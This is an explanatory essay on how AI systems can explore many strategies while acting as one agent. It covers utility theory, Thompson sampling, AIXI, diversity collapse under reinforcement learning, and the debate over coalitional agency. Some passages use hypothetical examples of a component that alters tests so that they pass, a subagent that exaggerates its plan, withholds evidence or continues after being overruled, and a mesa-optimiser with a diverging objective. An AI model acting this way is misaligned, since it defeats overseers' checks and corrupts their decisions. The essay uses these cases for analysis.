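# Internal coherence and subagent exploration in advanced AI: how a system can explore many strategies and still act as one agent

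## What do coherence, subagents and exploration mean?

In AI research, coherence is roughly the degree to which a system acts as one agent with one set of aims. A subagent is a part of the system that has aims of its own. Both ideas matter to AI safety because a capable system has to try many strategies, hypotheses and plans, most of which turn out to be wrong, and also has to act. For example, a program that repairs software can draft a dozen patches before submitting one.

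People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, often assume that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal relentlessly. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called this supposed property "supercoherence" and argued that intelligence tends instead to make behaviour inconsistent and self-undermining. Other writers doubt that even an ideal agent would have a single goal. They picture a coalitional agent, whose subagents keep their separate aims and make choices by bargaining, betting or voting. People in both disputes often use the same words to mean different things.

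### Agents, preferences and utility

An agent is a system whose behaviour one can usefully predict by assuming that it picks actions to bring about certain outcomes. For example, hardly anyone could predict a chess program's moves by reading its code, but anyone who knows chess can assume it is trying to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen. Under this definition, an agent doesn't need to have experiences or contain an explicitly written goal. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent is an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act.

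An agent prefers one option to another if it finds it more desirable. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. For a finite list of options, preferences are complete and transitive if and only if every option can be given a number such that the agent prefers the option with the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function. It describes the agent's preferences, but the agent need not contain or know the numbers.

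A ranking alone does not help much with risky choices, such as one between a small chance of something very good and a large chance of something tolerable. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering the traveller a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff and adjusting the odds until it seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok's utility is also 3/4, the average of the two prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by how likely it believes that outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent can be described as such a maximiser if its preferences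 over lotteries satisfy a short list of conditions, including completeness and transitivity.

The scale is arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would represent the traveller's preferences as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. Two travellers with identical numbers may care about their holidays to very different degrees, so nobody can add one person's utility to another's without first choosing how to convert between their scales. The same difficulty arises when adding up the utilities of several subagents.

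### How a cycle of preferences wastes money

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version set in a dean's office in 1955. A new academic can hold one of three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C because prestige matters more than pay between neighbouring ranks, but prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 matters more than the difference in prestige.

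The academic starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The academic preferred each new option to the one before, but ends up with A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

An academic who knows that all three offers are coming can avoid this by reasoning backwards from the last one. At that point the academic would pay to move from B to A, so accepting B earlier means ending up with A and less money. The academic prefers C to that outcome, and so stops at C.

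Gustafsson grants the point and rearranges the offers. The academic again holds A, but the dean begins by asking for a small fee to leave A alone for good. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B in place of A, and if the academic refuses again, the dean offers C. The academic would accept C at the last offer, so refusing B means getting C. The academic prefers B to C and would therefore accept B, so refusing to pay the fee means getting B. Because the academic prefers A to B even after paying a small fee, the academic pays, knowing the full arrangement and that refusing all three offers would have kept A for free. If the preferences stay the same when the sums change slightly, a longer chain of offers can extract more than a million dollars.

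This loss can happen even when no one is exploiting the agent. A software agent that rewrites a program from design A to design C, then to B, then back to A, uses computing time and ends up with the design it started with.

How would anyone come by such preferences? A puzzle about cars in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one route. Suppose that a buyer compares the first car with the second by speed, the second with the third by safety, and the third with the first by beauty. Each criterion taken alone puts the cars in a perfectly good order. Let a different criterion settle each pair, though, and the choices can run in a circle. A mind in which a different part took charge of each comparison would be open to the same fault, which is one reason why the theory of preferences bears on subagents at all. (Incomplete preferences, under which an agent neither ranks some pairs of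 options nor finds them equally good, are a separate problem from cycles.)

### Three meanings of "coherence"

An agent has coherent preferences if one utility function can describe them. The academic in the dean's office does not have coherent preferences. Decision theorists usually mean this by "coherence", but two other senses are common in writing about AI, and a system can be coherent in any one sense without being coherent in the other two.

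Consistent behaviour means doing the same thing each time the same task comes up. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this in language models. They generally put the same question to the same model at least 30 times, changing the random seed and, on some tests, the worked examples shown before it. They then split the model's error into bias, which comes from repeating the same mistake, and variance, which comes from answering differently between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and the paper describes errors at a score of 1 as random.

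Being coherent in this sense is very different from having a sensible set of goals. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a rock would count as extremely coherent by this standard, as would a broken model that gives one answer to every question. A nearly perfect model whose few remaining errors happened to be random would count as very incoherent. The objection is fair, and it had some effect. One of the "Hot Mess" authors replied beneath the critique that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The "Hot Mess" abstract now uses "error-incoherence" where the version RobertM quoted had "incoherence".

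In the remaining sense, a system is coherent when its parts do not waste effort working against one another. This sense is easily confused with consistency of preferences, as Sohl-Dickstein's survey illustrates. Six raters with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning sorted 60 entities by coherence, including animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models. To make the question clearer, Sohl-Dickstein phrased it in three ways: whether a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, whether the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and whether the entity is free of self-undermining behaviour. The first two phrasings are about preferences, while the last is at least partly about coordination. The raters disagreed widely, although the people who sorted the same list by intelligence mostly agreed. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that the coherence raters had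 interpreted the question differently from one another.

They also tended to rate the more intelligent organisations as less coherent. Whether that is right depends on which sense of coherence is meant. A firm might start with eight people in one room making a single product. Twenty years later it employs ten thousand, runs its own data centres and sells in forty countries. The firm is more capable, but its parts are less coordinated: two divisions are building rival messaging services, and the sales staff promise features that the engineers have dropped. Its behaviour may still have become more consistent. A customer who wants a refund now gets the same answer from any of four hundred clerks, whereas the eight founders used to decide according to mood. The board's preferences may also be as coherent as ever, since it ranks every plan by expected profit and nobody could drain its money through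 a cycle of trades that it willingly accepts.

A single player can also be coherent in one sense but not in another. A good rock-paper-scissors player has a clear aim and coherent preferences, but behaves inconsistently on purpose, because varying the throws helps achieve that aim.

### From a strategy to a subagent

The parts of a system can also differ in how much they resemble agents. They range from a strategy, which is a way of acting that the system can try out and need not have any goals, to a complete second copy of a model working from its own instructions. A program that repairs software can illustrate the stages in between.

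| Part of the system | Example | If its usual means fail | Subagent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy on a list | "Undo the latest change" | The program tries the next item | No |
| Learned heuristic | A habit of adding a check wherever a value might be missing | The habit misfires or does nothing | No, though some authors would say yes |
| Part with its own aims | A component that works to make the tests pass, even at the program's expense | It finds another way, such as altering the tests | Yes |
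| Separate copy of a model | A second copy with instructions to hunt for security flaws | It looks for another way to carry out its instructions | Usually |

The most useful definition of a subagent here is a part of an agent that has its own aims and would act differently if it alone were in charge. A heuristic meets only the second condition. With the heuristic in sole charge, the repair program would do nothing but add checks, but the heuristic has no aim. The third column gives a rough test for an aim, which is whether the part finds another route when its usual one is blocked. A mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, would pass that test, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

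An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task, hands the pieces to other agents and combines what they return. Engineers commonly call those helpers subagents regardless of how they work internally, but being a separate agent is not enough to tell whether a helper meets the stricter definition. A copy told to look for security flaws normally does, since it would spend the whole budget on them if it could, but a copy that only converts files from one format to another barely does.

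Authors differ on what counts as a subagent. The idea that a mind is made up of smaller agents is old and familiar from Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986). Kaj Sotala, writing about the human mind, describes subagents as independently acting components that may differ in their goals and beliefs, but allows a weaker reading in which they are passive sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn. On that reading, some entries in the second row of the table would already count as subagents.

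The shards in shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, are also borderline subagents. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that is built up by reinforcement and activated by particular situations. For example, when a friend smiles at a joke, the smile rewards the person who told it and strengthens the thoughts that led to it. A shard could be anything from a reflex to something that plans. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* is even more abstract. It uses "subagent" to mean a utility function with a veto on a committee. These subagents describe incomplete preferences and need not correspond to any component that an engineer could find.

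### Exploration and exploitation

An agent exploits when it chooses the action that looks best on present evidence, and explores when it chooses an action partly to learn from it, despite expecting a worse immediate result.

A delivery driver knows a route that takes 30 minutes and hears of a new road that the driver thinks is equally likely to take 20 minutes or 45. The new road is two and a half minutes slower on average, so a driver who cared only about today would keep to the old route. But if the new road turns out to be faster, the driver saves ten minutes on every later trip, and if it turns out to be slower, the driver never takes it again. The new road is therefore well worth trying with a year of deliveries ahead, but not on the last day before retirement.

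Exploration can be deliberate as well as random. A program that repairs software may run a test that fixes nothing, because the result will show which of two explanations of a fault is correct. A system can also explore without acting in the world, by comparing plans in thought. A bad plan then only uses some computing time, provided that the system drops it.

### Where the two demands collide

Exploration needs variety inside the system, because the system learns little more from ten plans based on the same assumption than from one. To act as a single agent, however, it has to turn that variety into one course of action, at least where actions exclude each other or cannot be undone. For example, ten processes can read ten files at once, but they cannot each install their own version of the same program.

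*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, another piece by Sotala, describes coherence roughly as a readiness to switch strategies whenever the agent becomes aware of one that serves its goals better. By that standard, a system that explores, finds a better strategy and switches to it is acting coherently, even if its behavior looks inconsistent from day to day.

How hard it is for a system to abandon an option depends on what the option is. The system can easily delete a strategy from a list. A learned heuristic may keep firing out of habit. A subagent has its own aims, which the system's chosen course may not serve. It may then have reason to exaggerate the prospects of its own plan or withhold evidence for a rival, and it may carry on with its plan after the system has decided against it. A mild form of this in people is akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, as when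 someone resolves to work and then puts it off. Sotala suggests that disagreement between subagents may partly explain akrasia.

The component in the table that works to make tests pass is a simple case. Suppose another part of the program discovers that the tests are wrong. This discovery is useful to the program as a whole, which should change course, but it gives the component a reason to keep the old tests. A designer could avoid the conflict by keeping every candidate as just a strategy on a list, if a system built that way can still explore widely enough.

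## Can an agent with a single goal explore many strategies without subagents?

The delivery driver has one goal, shorter trips, and can try a new road without a subagent that favours new roads. A small numerical example shows when such an agent explores and how it can fail to explore.

### One goal plus uncertainty

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of n rounds and cares only about its total earnings. Option A always pays 0.6. Option B pays either 1 every round or 0 every round, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it pays 1. B's expected payoff in any single round is therefore 0.3, half of A's.

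However, one try of B reveals which kind it is. If B is good, the agent stays with it and earns n in total. If B is worthless, the agent has lost one round and plays A for the other n − 1. Trying B first is therefore worth

0.3n + 0.7 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.72n − 0.42

against 0.6n for playing A throughout. With three rounds this comes to 1.74 against 1.8, so the agent should stick to A. With four it is 2.46 against 2.4, and from there on trying B pays. With ten rounds it is 6.78 against 6.

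The value of information is how much knowing something would improve the agent's expected result. If someone told the agent for free whether B was good, it could expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 over ten rounds, so the information is worth 1.2. Finding out by trying B costs 0.42 on average, because the agent has a 70% chance of losing one payment of 0.6. The agent explores because 1.2 is more than 0.42, and it judges both plans by total earnings.

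Now suppose the agent gives B only a 5% chance of being good. Over ten rounds, trying B first is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.6 × 9 = 5.63, less than the 6 it can get from A. So it plays A ten times. Playing A provides no evidence about B, so the agent still gives B a 5% chance at the end. If B was good, the agent has missed 4 points without learning that B was the better choice.

As with the driver, a longer future can make exploring worthwhile, and an agent that gives B a 5% chance should try it if there are at least 29 rounds. But if the agent discounts later rewards, even an endless future may not be enough. An agent that values each round 10% less than the one before will play A forever if it gives B a 5% chance. It will try B only if it gives B at least a 13% chance, the same threshold as for an agent with exactly ten rounds.

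### Dogmatic priors

The agent in this example has made no error by its own standards. It started with an unlucky prior, or set of initial probabilities, and its choices kept it from correcting them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how severe this problem can be, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI starts by giving some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, so it never rules out the true environment in advance, provided that environment is computable. It then revises those probabilities as evidence comes in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

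Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow a chosen policy, meaning a complete rule for how to act. The policy can be any that a program could carry out, however foolish. Most of the prior's weight goes to a world that looks normal while the agent obeys the policy but gives no reward ever again after the agent first departs from it. While the agent obeys, it observes exactly what it would in the normal world, so it never gets evidence against this one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior gives this world about 99% of the weight, departing from the policy is worth less than 0.01, and the agent will obey as long as it expects obedience to bring more than that.

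In a task where the agent earns a point for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. The agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it avoids.

Leike and Hutter regard these priors as unnatural, and the result has exceptions. For example, an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting bits because it ignores threats about the future. But the agent that gave B a 5% chance got stuck even though there was nothing strange about its prior.

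One suggested fix is to add an exploration component. In BayesExp, an existing design, the agent switches for a while to maximising what it expects to learn whenever that amount is large enough. This component is close to being a subagent, because it would do nothing but seek knowledge if it alone were in charge. If this were the only fix, it would weaken the case that a single-goal agent can explore without subagents, but another fix keeps every action aimed at reward.

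### Drawing one hypothesis at a time

The method is called Thompson sampling, after W. R. Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability and draws one at random, with more likely hypotheses drawn more often. It then acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, updates all the probabilities based on what happened, and draws again.

In the example with a 5% prior, the agent has a 5% chance in each round of drawing "B is good" and trying B, and a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. If B turns out to be good, the agent keeps choosing it. If not, the probability of the hypothesis drops to zero and the agent never tries B again. This wastes fewer trials than dithering, the common practice of usually taking the best-looking action but sometimes a random one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that the simplest form of dithering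 spreads its experiments equally over all the actions, whatever the agent has learned about them.

| Rule, over ten rounds | Earnings if B is good | Earnings if B is worthless | Average, if the chance that B is good is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Try B first | 10 | 5.4 | 5.63 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.95 | 5.76 | 5.82 |

The agent's own beliefs imply that Thompson sampling is slightly worse than always playing A. Thompson sampling protects against a bad prior, but it sometimes gives up a lot of reward to do so. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. Suppose one safe option yields a reward of 0.99, and among a hundred others exactly one yields 1 and the rest yield nothing. Over a hundred rounds, always taking the safe option loses 1 point compared with knowing the answer. Thompson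 sampling loses about 50, because it acts on one hypothesis at a time, and under every hypothesis it can draw, the best option is one of the hundred. It therefore never takes the safe option, even though that is the best compromise between the hypotheses.

### Why the agent must commit

In the two-option example, the agent needs to act on each draw for only one round, but many discoveries require a long series of steps that produce a reward only at the end.

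*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) studied this with neural networks that learn to play video games. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually lead to. The bootstrapped version keeps several sets of these estimates, each computed by a separate branch, or "head", of one network. At the start of each episode (one complete attempt at the task), it picks a head at random and follows that head's estimates to the end. The heads begin with different random settings, so they disagree most about actions the program has rarely tried.

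One of their tests used a row of positions with a small reward at the left end, near the start, and a large one at the far right. Suppose the large reward is thirty steps away and half the heads favour going right at every position. A program that draws a new head at each step has about a one in a billion chance of going right all thirty times, while one that keeps the same head for the whole episode has a one in two chance. In practice, some head only needs to overrate the next untried step, not be right about the whole route from the beginning, because learning then passes that overestimate back to earlier positions.

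Osband and colleagues compared this with two variants built on the same network, one that drew a new head at every step and one that chose each step by a vote among the heads. Only the version that kept one head for a whole episode performed well as the row grew longer. With voting, if a single head rates the untried step highly, the others outvote it and the program never tests that head's estimate.

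On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than ordinary DQN, though their best scores were roughly similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very sparse, it reached the first key after 20 million frames, while ordinary DQN had found no reward after 200 million. Bootstrapped DQN then failed to learn properly from this success, so better exploration did not solve the game.

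Osband and colleagues found that once the heads had learned to play, a majority vote often scored higher than any single head. The same set of estimates can therefore support both exploration and unified action, if the program follows one head while it is learning and combines them when the aim is a high score.

The heads resemble subagents in that each would play differently if it alone chose the actions, but their estimates are all of the same score. They favor different ways of getting points but share the goal of getting them, and no head gains anything by misleading the others.

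The same division of labour works with language models. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built a Thompson sampler from three language models. One proposes a hypothesis about the world, another acts on it for an episode, and the third then revises the agent's written knowledge. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), this agent keeps the efficient exploration of the original algorithm and can succeed at difficult language tasks such as Wordle.

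### Exploring enough to be right, and too much to survive

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is also asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected gap between what the agent will earn from its current position and the most that any agent could earn from there shrinks to zero over time. The proof requires that the agent's list of possible environments, which may be infinitely long, includes the true one, and that the agent follows each draw for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about.

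This happens because the probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps sampling it. When the agent instead samples a false hypothesis that predicts more reward, it acts on that hypothesis, gets less reward than predicted, and lowers the hypothesis's probability. A bad prior can delay this process but cannot stop it.

The theorem has two large limitations. It gives no rate, so the delay could be longer than any agent's life. It also compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal. To show that the total loss grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

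In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption. They considered agents with a strong form of the guarantee, under which an agent must eventually act optimally in every computable environment. They also assumed that the real world offers no way to get almost maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

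The proof begins by supposing that the agent stops trying some course of action after the thousandth time. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it the next try would bring maximal reward forever. The guarantee requires the agent to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop. It must try every course of action again and again, including the dangerous ones. If one of these carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for a weaker guarantee, and conclude that the known designs of this kind, including one based on Thompson sampling, all explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated.

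It is therefore sometimes sensible for an agent to stop exploring, even though this looked like a failure in the two-option example. Cohen and colleagues make this point about AIXI, which may decide that further experiments are not worth the risk. As a compromise, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often.

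The danger comes from acting on hypotheses when mistakes can't be undone, and it would be just as great for an agent made of many subagents. An agent can avoid much of it by comparing plans in thought before acting, but only if its model of the world is good enough to show what is wrong with a reckless plan.

### Does training for correct answers narrow the search?

Language models offer a practical test, because developers often train them towards a single measurable goal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Much of the evidence suggests that models trained this way don't keep trying many approaches, so one goal may not be enough for exploration.

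Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the original models solved more when both had many tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its trained version by about 9% at 128 tries. In another experiment, the success rate on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

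Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since a model with many tries has many chances to guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that, by this measure, training helped at every number of tries. But guessing cannot explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming tasks, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. They also read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

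A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) suggests that the training mostly makes good solutions more frequent. There were 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 tries. Longer training also modestly improved the reasoning itself.

Pass@k does not distinguish how often a model succeeds from how many different ways it can succeed. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, separated the two with a benchmark of problems that have several correct solutions, such as colouring a network so that no two neighbours match. Their checker identifies which solution the model found and whether it is correct. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training reduced the variety of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons.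 Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one common method, that number fell to as low as 22.

The strongest models also produce little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered 128 colouring problems eight times each and got every answer right, but gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 tries produced between one and four different ones. These tests covered only finished models, so they cannot show how much of the lack of variety came from reinforcement learning.

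Repeating one correct answer makes a model more coherent, in the sense that it behaves more consistently. This is harmless if the user needs only one answer, but it becomes a problem when the model faces something new. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that the loss of variety spreads from problems the model has already solved to unsolved ones, where it most needs to explore.

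### Why variety disappears and what restores it

All correct answers earn the same reward, so the goal itself does not favour one over another. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the narrowing to how the model learns. Training can only reinforce solutions that the model happens to produce, so a solution that is slightly more common early on gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still. If the model uses a method 1% of the time, a batch of 16 answers will leave it out 85% of the time, and the method has less chance to recover as it becomes rarer.

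Much as with option B, the learner stops sampling something and so stops receiving evidence in its favour. But the agent in that example had weighed the downside of trying B, whereas this kind of training includes no estimate of what a rare method might be worth later.

D'Aliberti and colleagues tested a simple remedy called Re:Max, which stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and trains the model equally on each, however often it turned up. On a model with half a billion parameters, Re:Max raised the share of problems solved within eight tries by 90% compared with a standard method, and gave 1.9 times as many effective solutions (a count that gives little weight to rare ones). When the researchers changed a problem, for example by forbidding a colour, models trained with Re:Max were more likely to have a working alternative among their earlier answers. However, Re:Max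 can only preserve solutions the model has already found.

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) replay solutions that the model could produce before training, but only when training begins to suppress them. Song and colleagues instead add a bonus for answers that the model has rarely given, which assigns a rough value to information. Making the trained model's output more random is less effective. Yue and colleagues found that this helped a little, but the trained models still did worse than the originals.

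Narrowing may also eventually reduce accuracy. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained two families of models with five common recipes. Accuracy rose for a time, then dropped abruptly after the models had lost most of their distinct strategies. Two of the recipes penalized drift from a reference model, but this did not prevent the collapse. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments, accuracy held steady or improved while variety shrank, so narrowing does not always lead to a collapse, at least within the length of their training runs.

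Huang and colleagues' own method uses another language model to suggest several approaches to each training question. The model being trained learns to use all of them, and a balancing term keeps any one from dominating. Accuracy improved by up to 13.4 percentage points over the other methods. As with replay, the approaches are alternative ways to solve the same problems, the same check for correctness applies to each, and none has an aim of its own.

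Exploration therefore requires varied hypotheses about how to reach a goal, but not varied goals. The case for this is strongest when the agent can represent the true environment and has enough compute. Thompson sampling's guarantee depends on the true environment being among the agent's hypotheses, and Osband and colleagues note that calculating the ideal amount of exploration is intractable even for very simple systems. A real agent has to leave out most hypotheses and may choose badly which ones to keep, so some researchers argue that bounded agents need conflicting viewpoints.

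## Why might a capable agent need parts that disagree?

In *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the example of a child playing with blocks to explain how a mind can work through conflict between its parts. One process in the child's mind, Builder, works to make a tower taller, while another, Wrecker, works to knock it down. Both belong to a larger process that keeps the child playing, which competes with hunger and tiredness. Minsky proposed that a long conflict between Builder and Wrecker weakens this larger process, so hunger takes over and the child goes off to eat. The child's mind can therefore contain many conflicts while the child does one thing at a time.

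Many of Minsky's agents only do something simple, such as grasping a block, and are closer to heuristics than to subagents. Sotala, whose subagents are larger parts of a person, gives a physical reason to expect such divisions in any large mind. The brain keeps relevant memories in many places, and on one hypothesis they have to take turns to reach the neurons that evaluate a decision. Sending everything through one central point would slow a mind down, so specialised parts working in parallel are more efficient.

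Sotala's other reason is social. If a community punishes people for some trait, a person who has it benefits from suppressing it in public but keeping the desire to express it when it is safe. An AI might have a similar incentive to be inconsistent if it is trained to satisfy many people with conflicting opinions, but might not if it is trained towards one goal.

Specialisation doesn't require disagreement, though. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, gives biologists specialised help without having any goals. A mind could work the same way, with one planner that has goals and many tools that have none. To show that a capable agent needs parts that disagree, one has to find something this arrangement does badly.

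### The argument from new concepts

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks AIXI handles new concepts poorly. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis, whereas scientists usually start without the right one and spend most of their effort constructing it.

Ngo's example is the long search for a theory that unites quantum physics with general relativity. One bit of evidence can halve a list of equally likely theories, so a thousand physicists contributing one bit each could have cut a list of 2 to the power of 1,000 theories down to one. That list would have far more theories than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the main difficulty can't have been weighing up known candidates.

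In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo argues that we should reason with models, which can be partly right, rather than with propositions that are simply true or false. For example, the claim that the Earth is a sphere is mostly true, and all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. But it would be badly wrong to conclude that the top of a mountain is as close to the Earth's centre as the sea floor. The spherical model works for some purposes and fails for others, so an agent needs several models and some way of choosing between them.

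New concepts can also unsettle an agent's goals. Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven. If they later conclude that souls, heaven and hell do not exist, they could keep the goal and base every decision on increasingly strained hypotheticals in which God exists. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or replace it with a similar one, such as avoiding torture while alive, but the original goal does not determine which replacement is best.

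The last step in Ngo's argument concerns parts that have learned different concepts. Suppose one part of a program that repairs software plans to rewrite a database in forty steps, each of which looks correct. Another part, which has learned from records of past breakdowns, has no concepts for these steps and can't point to a mistake in any of them, but it objects because the plan resembles changes that ended badly. Ngo thinks the agent should be able to take this objection into account when it decides, even though the objection doesn't translate into the planner's terms. Forcing both parts to use one set of concepts would risk losing the warning, much as merging two political factions tends to neglect some of the issues that one of them cared about.

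### From several models to several aims

This is a good argument for keeping several models, but a model can disagree with the planner without having a goal of its own. Suppose that 90% of the planner's recommended repairs succeed, and that a second model raises an alarm for 60% of the repairs that would fail and 5% of those that would succeed. Out of 1,000 recommended repairs, it would raise 60 alarms for the 100 failures and 45 for the 900 successes. A repair that sets off the alarm therefore fails 57% of the time, and a program with a single goal can take this into account without understanding why.

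The calculation relies on a record of similar repairs. A plan built on a newly invented concept has no such record, so the program has to judge how much to trust each part in an unfamiliar situation. Ngo's argument is strongest in this case, but it still shows only that the parts will make conflicting predictions.

Ngo expects conflicting aims for a separate reason. The biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win conflicts. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that protect their own interests and bargain with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic.

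Ngo acknowledges that this assumes a lot. The subagents must know something about their own situation, which is speculative for AI systems and less plausible for smaller subagents. They also need lasting agreements, but a later version of the agent may be much smarter than the one that made a commitment and may want to break it. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones. Keeping commitments may also get easier, since a more capable agent can satisfy its earlier wishes while giving up little.

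Letting many subagents weigh in on every decision also has a drawback. Ngo connects it with what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which an organisation's divisions become so entangled that it works worse and worse. To avoid this, a coalition would need clear limits on what each subagent decides, or occasional reorganisations that the subagents could trust.

### Wyeth's reply

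Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whose advisor, Marcus Hutter, invented AIXI, objected to Ngo's view after hearing Ngo speak at a conference. He first argued that if every agent is by definition made of cooperating subagents, those subagents must have subagents of their own, and so on forever. Without a clear stopping point, he added, even a lump of metal might qualify as a coalition of atoms.

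Ngo replied that the division stops at parts whose tasks are too simple to require new concepts. A part that picks up a cup might score 1 if it succeeds within a second, 0 if it does not, and −10 if it knocks the cup over. One can describe this part as maximising utility, but planning only a second ahead differs little from habit.

Wyeth also pointed out that some useful agents have no subagents. A basic chess program looks ahead through possible moves, assumes its opponent will choose the best replies, and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI, is more flexible and can learn a variety of games from scratch with little adjustment. It predicts its next observation by averaging over a huge family of simple models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and chooses actions by simulating what might follow.

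These programs are counterexamples to the claim that all agents are coalitions. They are weaker evidence about agents that have to invent concepts, because the chess program's designers supplied its concepts and MC-AIXI-CTW's designers fixed the kind of model it can choose.

MC-AIXI-CTW also illustrates Wyeth's alternative to a coalition, because it keeps many incompatible models that don't compete for control. Wyeth strongly suspects that harder problems have similar solutions, and that people settle for subagents because emergence is elegant and mysterious. Wyeth thinks evolution and training keep a structure only if it helps the agent form accurate beliefs and achieve its goals, so further optimisation should turn most subagents into mere components.

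As evidence, Wyeth observed that the best machine-learning systems don't look much like coalitions. Nobody makes a top game-playing program by combining ten separate ones. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees, work well on some problems, but each tree is too weak to resemble a negotiator. Wyeth also thought that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, did not seem worthwhile.

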